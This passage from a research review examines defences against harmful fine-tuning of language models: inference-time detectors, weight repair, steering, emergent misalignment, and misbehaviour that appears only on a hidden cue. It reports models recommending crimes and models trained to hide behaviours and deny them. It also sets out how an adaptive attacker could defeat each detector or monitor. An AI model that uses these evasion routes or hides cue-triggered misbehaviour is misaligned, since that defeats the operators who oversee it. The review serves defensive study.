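where gₛ is the gradient for safe answers under the shifted activations, and gₕ and g̃ₕ are the gradients for harmful answers before and after the simulated update. The last term steers the model towards weights where harmful training makes slow progress. Each step costs about four times as much as ordinary safety training, but the company pays this only once.

After a fine-tune on partly harmful data, the combination of Vaccine and Booster had the lowest harm score on OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content safer and Booster mainly preserves refusals. However, they tested ten prompts with one training run per method, which is too little data to show which method is better. The 50% rate means five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere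 from 20% to 80%.

Defences of this kind also failed against the determined attackers in TamperBench, where every model became seriously harmful under its worst attack.

### What fine-tuning services do

Microsoft screens the uploaded data and tests the finished model, and these checks cover different risks. Akram and colleagues point out that screening can miss paraphrased or hidden harmful examples, and that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a company from inspecting all the data. Screening also can't detect the damage that training on harmless data can do, but testing the finished model can, provided the test requests resemble those of real users.

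Companies can also monitor how customers use a model afterwards, as OpenAI did with Fraser and colleagues' account.

When a model fails Microsoft's test, the customer has to change the data or settings and train again. A weight repair or an inference-time defence could make retraining unnecessary for some of these models. Microsoft would then need to repeat the safety test with the defence in place, and the customer would need to repeat the task tests.

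### Which defence is available when, and what could a combination add?

| Stage | Who can act | Main advantage | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | The company that aligns the base model | Covers every later fine-tune | Enough harmful training usually overcomes it |
| During fine-tuning | Whoever runs the training | Limits damage while the model learns its task | Comes too late for a finished model |
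| After, in the weights | Anyone who has the weights | Adds no running cost and stays in downloaded copies | Can damage the task, and further training can undo it |
| At inference | Whoever runs the model | Easy to adjust or switch off | Missing from downloaded copies |

A guard during training is the natural first step for a hosting company that runs the training, because it prevents damage with little overhead. Someone who downloads a finished model can only repair the weights or add a defence at inference. When task accuracy matters most, a detector at inference is the safer choice because it doesn't change the answers it lets through.

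Combining defences at different stages could help if they fail on different requests. Suppose a guard during training cuts the share of harmful requests that get harmful answers from 24% to 3%, and a detector catches 90% of those that remain. The share falls to 0.3%. But the remaining requests are probably the better disguised ones, and if the detector catches only half of them, the share is 1.5%. False refusals also add up, so two defences that each refuse 1% of harmless requests could together refuse nearly 2%.

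A weight repair changes the activations that a detector uses, so an operator should finish any repair before setting the detector's threshold. Aliev and colleagues ran OneShot and HyperSafe separately, so their results don't show whether a gentler repair followed by a detector would beat either one alone.

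## Which harms and which attackers does inference-time recovery not stop?

An inference-time defence is part of the serving software, so whoever runs that software can remove it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs a model on their own computer can switch off Any-Depth Alignment's checks or change the model. They consider the method most realistic on servers the operator controls. A company that hosts a model can keep a defence in place for every user, but it loses that protection if it releases the weights or someone steals them. Building the defence into the weights isn't a dependable substitute. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple methods can defeat those defences too.

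### Harmful answers to harmless questions

Some fine-tuned models give harmful answers to ordinary questions that a model has no reason to refuse. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

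In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different problem from lost refusal, and restoring refusal may not fix it.

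These conversations contain little that would trigger most recovery methods. A prompt detector would correctly classify the question about money as harmless. SecDecoding would barely intervene, because neither of its two small models is likely to refuse. An anchor model that is mixed in only for the first few tokens might not help either, since a list of honest ideas and a list of crimes can begin with the same words. These are inferences from how the methods work, not test results.

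A check during the answer has a better chance of catching harm, because the harmful text is there to detect. But it could miss bad advice that sounds reasonable. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The dataset creators had already removed every answer that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Training on the remaining answers still made all four models misaligned, at rates of 17% to 35% on the eight standard questions.

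### Steering a misaligned model back

Steering can act on every answer, so it doesn't need a harmful prompt. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as flattery or making up facts. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes, researchers find a vector by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and comparing the activations. To weaken the trait, they subtract the vector from the activations while the model runs.

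Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering models away from it suppressed misalignment while keeping incoherent answers at 10% or less.

Later experiments on fine-tuned models range from almost complete repair to a modest improvement:

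| Model | Fine-tuning data | Measure | Before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bad medical, legal or security advice | Misaligned answers | 17–28% | About 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Risky financial advice | Honesty score on the MASK test (higher is better) | 46.2% | 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method |
| Gemma 3 4B | Racist comments on photographs | Misalignment score, 0–100 | 70.7 | 50.4 |
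| Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | Insecure code | Answers with unwanted code, out of 115 | 49–83 | 17–32 |

The first row is a best case from Vetter and colleagues, who tried about 30 features per model. The features that were best at making an aligned Qwen or Gemma 2 model misbehave did not reliably repair the misaligned versions. An operator would therefore have to test candidate features on each damaged model, which requires knowing that the model is damaged.

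Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) obtained the Llama result in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* by steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model. The original model had scored 56.3%, so steering made the damaged model more honest than it was before fine-tuning. But the score measures only honesty, so it doesn't show whether a direction for one trait also repairs other misbehaviour, such as recommending crimes.

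In the third row, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports a better result from retraining the model on about 2,000 harmless examples, which lowered the score to 40.8. Neither repair came close to the original model's score of 1.4.

The last row, from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), is less informative about harm because it counts answers to non-coding questions that contained code or referred to insecure programming. A harmless answer with a stray line of code would also count. Syed also calculated the direction on the same 115 prompts. The effect was similar on 12 new prompts, where the counts fell from between 3 and 9 to between 0 and 3.

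### What steering does to the rest of the model

Strong steering can make a model look safer by making it incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used steering to make models misbehave, and the rate of misaligned answers fell again at high strengths only because the text had degenerated. Stronger steering can also be less effective. When Gulati and Raval raised the strength at one layer from 1.1 to 1.7, the misalignment score rose from 55.3 to 69.1, almost the level without steering.

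Persona vectors can have the same problem. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for flattery and made-up facts from three chat models. At the highest strength, both traits fell below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama-3.1-8B away from making up facts, which reduced its coherence to 40%. These were the original models, in which the traits were already weak (4–34%). Fine-tuning on examples of the traits raised them to 89–100%, but they didn't test whether subtracting the vectors could undo that.

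Herbster and colleagues limit the damage by steering only tokens that need it. They project each token's activation onto the honesty direction to get a score ρ, and leave the token alone if ρ is above a threshold m. Below the threshold, one of their methods moves the score to a fixed target s and the other reflects it across the threshold:

- target: ρ′ = s
- mirror: ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

Suppose that m is 0, s is 2 and α is 1. The target method moves both a clearly dishonest token with a score of −3 and a borderline token with a score of −0.1 to 2. The mirror method moves the dishonest token to 3 but the borderline token only to 0.1. This difference matters because ordinary text in the Llama model often scored close to the threshold. Steering every token by the same amount lowered the model's results on all three tests of general ability. The target method also lowered them when steering Llama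 towards honesty, and the mirror method preserved them best.

Steering against one trait can also affect refusal. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, steering Llama against flattery during fine-tuning raised its harmful response rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. The change is small and comes from a single run, but an operator who adds a persona vector should still remeasure refusals.

### Models that misbehave only on a cue

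A fine-tuned model can behave well on every test question but badly when the prompt contains a particular cue, even if nobody deliberately trained it to respond to that cue. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. Even when the code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions and GPT-4.1 to at most 2.1%. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code-like template, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% for models trained on only 20% insecure code.

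The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Wang and colleagues reported that training a model on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment from insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* found that models passed the standard tests after similar retraining but still misbehaved in response to code-related cues, even after 10,000 harmless examples. Retraining that seems to remove the misbehaviour may therefore only make it depend on a cue.

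Images may work in a similar way. Gulati and Raval's most lightly trained model scored 1.2 for misalignment on text questions and 39.1 on questions about photographs. A developer who tested it only with text would have found almost no misalignment.

Researchers tested these cues on undefended models, so the likely performance of each defence is an inference:

- **Prompt detectors** would probably miss a harmless question that contains a cue. If the request itself is harmful, they might still catch it, unless the cue also shifts the activations they use. HyperSafe's 50 calibration prompts would be unlikely to include the cue, so its detector would not be adjusted for it.
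- **Anchor models** have not had the bad training, so the cue should mean nothing to them and they should still refuse a harmful request. On a harmless question, a few mixed tokens may not stop the fine-tuned model from giving a bad answer afterwards.
- **Checks during the answer** don't depend on recognising the cue. They could stop openly harmful text but would be weaker against plausible bad advice.
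- **Constant steering** stays on whether or not the cue is present. But an operator would normally choose its strength on prompts without the cue, and it may be too weak when the cue appears.

Steering can also help auditors look for hidden behaviour before a model is deployed. AuditBench is a set of models that researchers fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours and deny them when asked. With Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering, an automated investigator identified the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. This test involved behaviours that a model could describe. The method could miss some triggers, because a model may be unable to describe a cue it has learned only as a statistical pattern.

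### An attacker who designs the fine-tune around the defence

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use a safety detector's score, so nothing in the training objective directly raises or lowers it. Most experiments therefore show that the harm signal survives normal training, but they don't show that it would survive an attempt to remove it. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier defences against adversarial inputs also looked sound until researchers tested them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

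An adaptive attacker would look for the one property that a defence needs the fine-tuned model to keep:

| Defence | Property it needs | Closest test so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety prompt | The prompt still makes refusal more likely | Harmful answers rose from 1.1% to 18.1% when training included the prompt, although this was not an attack |
| Forced opening | The model finishes a refusal it has begun | Failed when Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuning changed what follows a refusal |
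| Anchor model | The anchor can outweigh a compliant opening, and the model continues from the anchor's words | AlignBeam's main experiments used public models that nobody had trained to defeat it |
| Added direction | Later layers still turn the direction into a refusal | SafetyLock held up against 10,000 harmful examples that did not target it |
| Detector | Harmful requests or answers still score above the threshold | Any-Depth Alignment's probe kept refusal at about 90% to 100% against harmful openings, after harmful training that did not target it |

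Of the methods in this table, only the forced opening was tested against fine-tuning that changed the property it depends on, and it failed. An anchor that stops after a few tokens has the same weakness. Added directions and detectors have shown encouraging results, but in easier tests. An added direction can also fail when nobody has targeted it. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to the damaged layers, and little refusal returned.

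An operator can recalibrate a detector if its scores have only shifted, so an attacker would try to make the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. No threshold would then separate the two, and the operator would need a different signal.

How easily an attacker can defeat these defences depends on their access. The attackers who defeated Lee and colleagues' weight repair changed the training objective, which a customer of a hosted service normally can't do. A customer who controls only the training examples would have to find data that lowers a detector's score indirectly. Teaching a model to continue past a refusal is simpler, because the customer can include examples of that behaviour. A hosted detector should therefore be harder to defeat than a forced opening, but this prediction needs to be tested with the access a customer has.

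### Long conversations, reasoning and tools

Most tests use a single request and a single answer. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty over five-turn conversations and compassion over ten-turn ones, using malicious system prompts as a stand-in for a misaligned model. All three of their steering methods kept the desired trait to the end. But steering every token equally made the model repeat itself more and, in the ten-turn conversations, made it less coherent. Small defects can build up because the model reads its own earlier answers. The two selective methods caused much less repetition.

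Detectors also face difficulty in long conversations, where a user can spread a harmful task over several requests that each look harmless. A prompt detector that scores only the latest message would have little evidence of harm, while one that processes the whole conversation might recognise the pattern. A check during the answer should do better because it can use everything written so far, but this too is an inference.

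Reasoning models produce long passages before they answer, which gives a detector more text to check. Zhang and colleagues tested two families of these models, gpt-oss and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning them further. Their probe kept refusal near 100% even when the model had to continue from 2,500 tokens of harmful text. The version that waits for the model to write a refusal did worse on DeepSeek. Asking a reasoning model to judge its own answer also worked poorly, because the model had to reason at length before it could judge well.

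A model's reasoning may also show signs of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice. The resulting models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. An operator could search for such statements, but their absence wouldn't show that the model was safe.

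A model that uses tools can do harm before it finishes its answer, and stopping the text won't restore a deleted file or recall a sent message. Zhang and colleagues suggest running their check immediately before each action, but leave this to future work. The check would also have to recognise a harmful command, which may look very different from the harmful prose in its training data.

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty steering on AI agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to deceive the other players. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to between 80% and 95%. This shows that steering can affect a group of agents over many moves and conversations. But the agents had not been through a harmful fine-tune, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can repair that kind of damage.

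### How much do these gaps matter in practice?

Defenders can argue that most customers aren't attackers. The experiments don't measure how many are, but harmless data weakened refusal in most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned versions, so accidental damage is common enough to justify a defence. HyperSafe's low harmful response rates come from models fine-tuned on harmless data. Emergent misalignment may also be less likely with ordinary human-written data. Vetter and colleagues found that training on web documents that strongly activated the misaligned features did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Developers who use another model to generate training data therefore have more reason to test for emergent misalignment.

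Combining defences also makes an attack harder. A fine-tune that teaches a model to abandon refusals would defeat a forced opening but could leave a detector working. To defeat both, an attacker would need data that changes two properties at once, and the more the training changes, the more likely an ordinary safety test is to detect it. This argument is weaker if the attack uses a hidden cue, because the model can pass the test and still misbehave when the cue appears.

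A hosting company's strongest advantage is that it can act after the attacker has finished. It can train a new probe on the uploaded model, change the threshold or add a check without telling the customer. Tian and colleagues' retrained probes still separated harmful from harmless requests after harmful fine-tuning, although that fine-tuning was not designed to hide the difference. The customer can respond by uploading a new version, but each attempt costs money and gives the company more evidence to investigate. These measures help only once the company notices the problem, and it may have little reason to investigate a model that misbehaves only on a rare cue.
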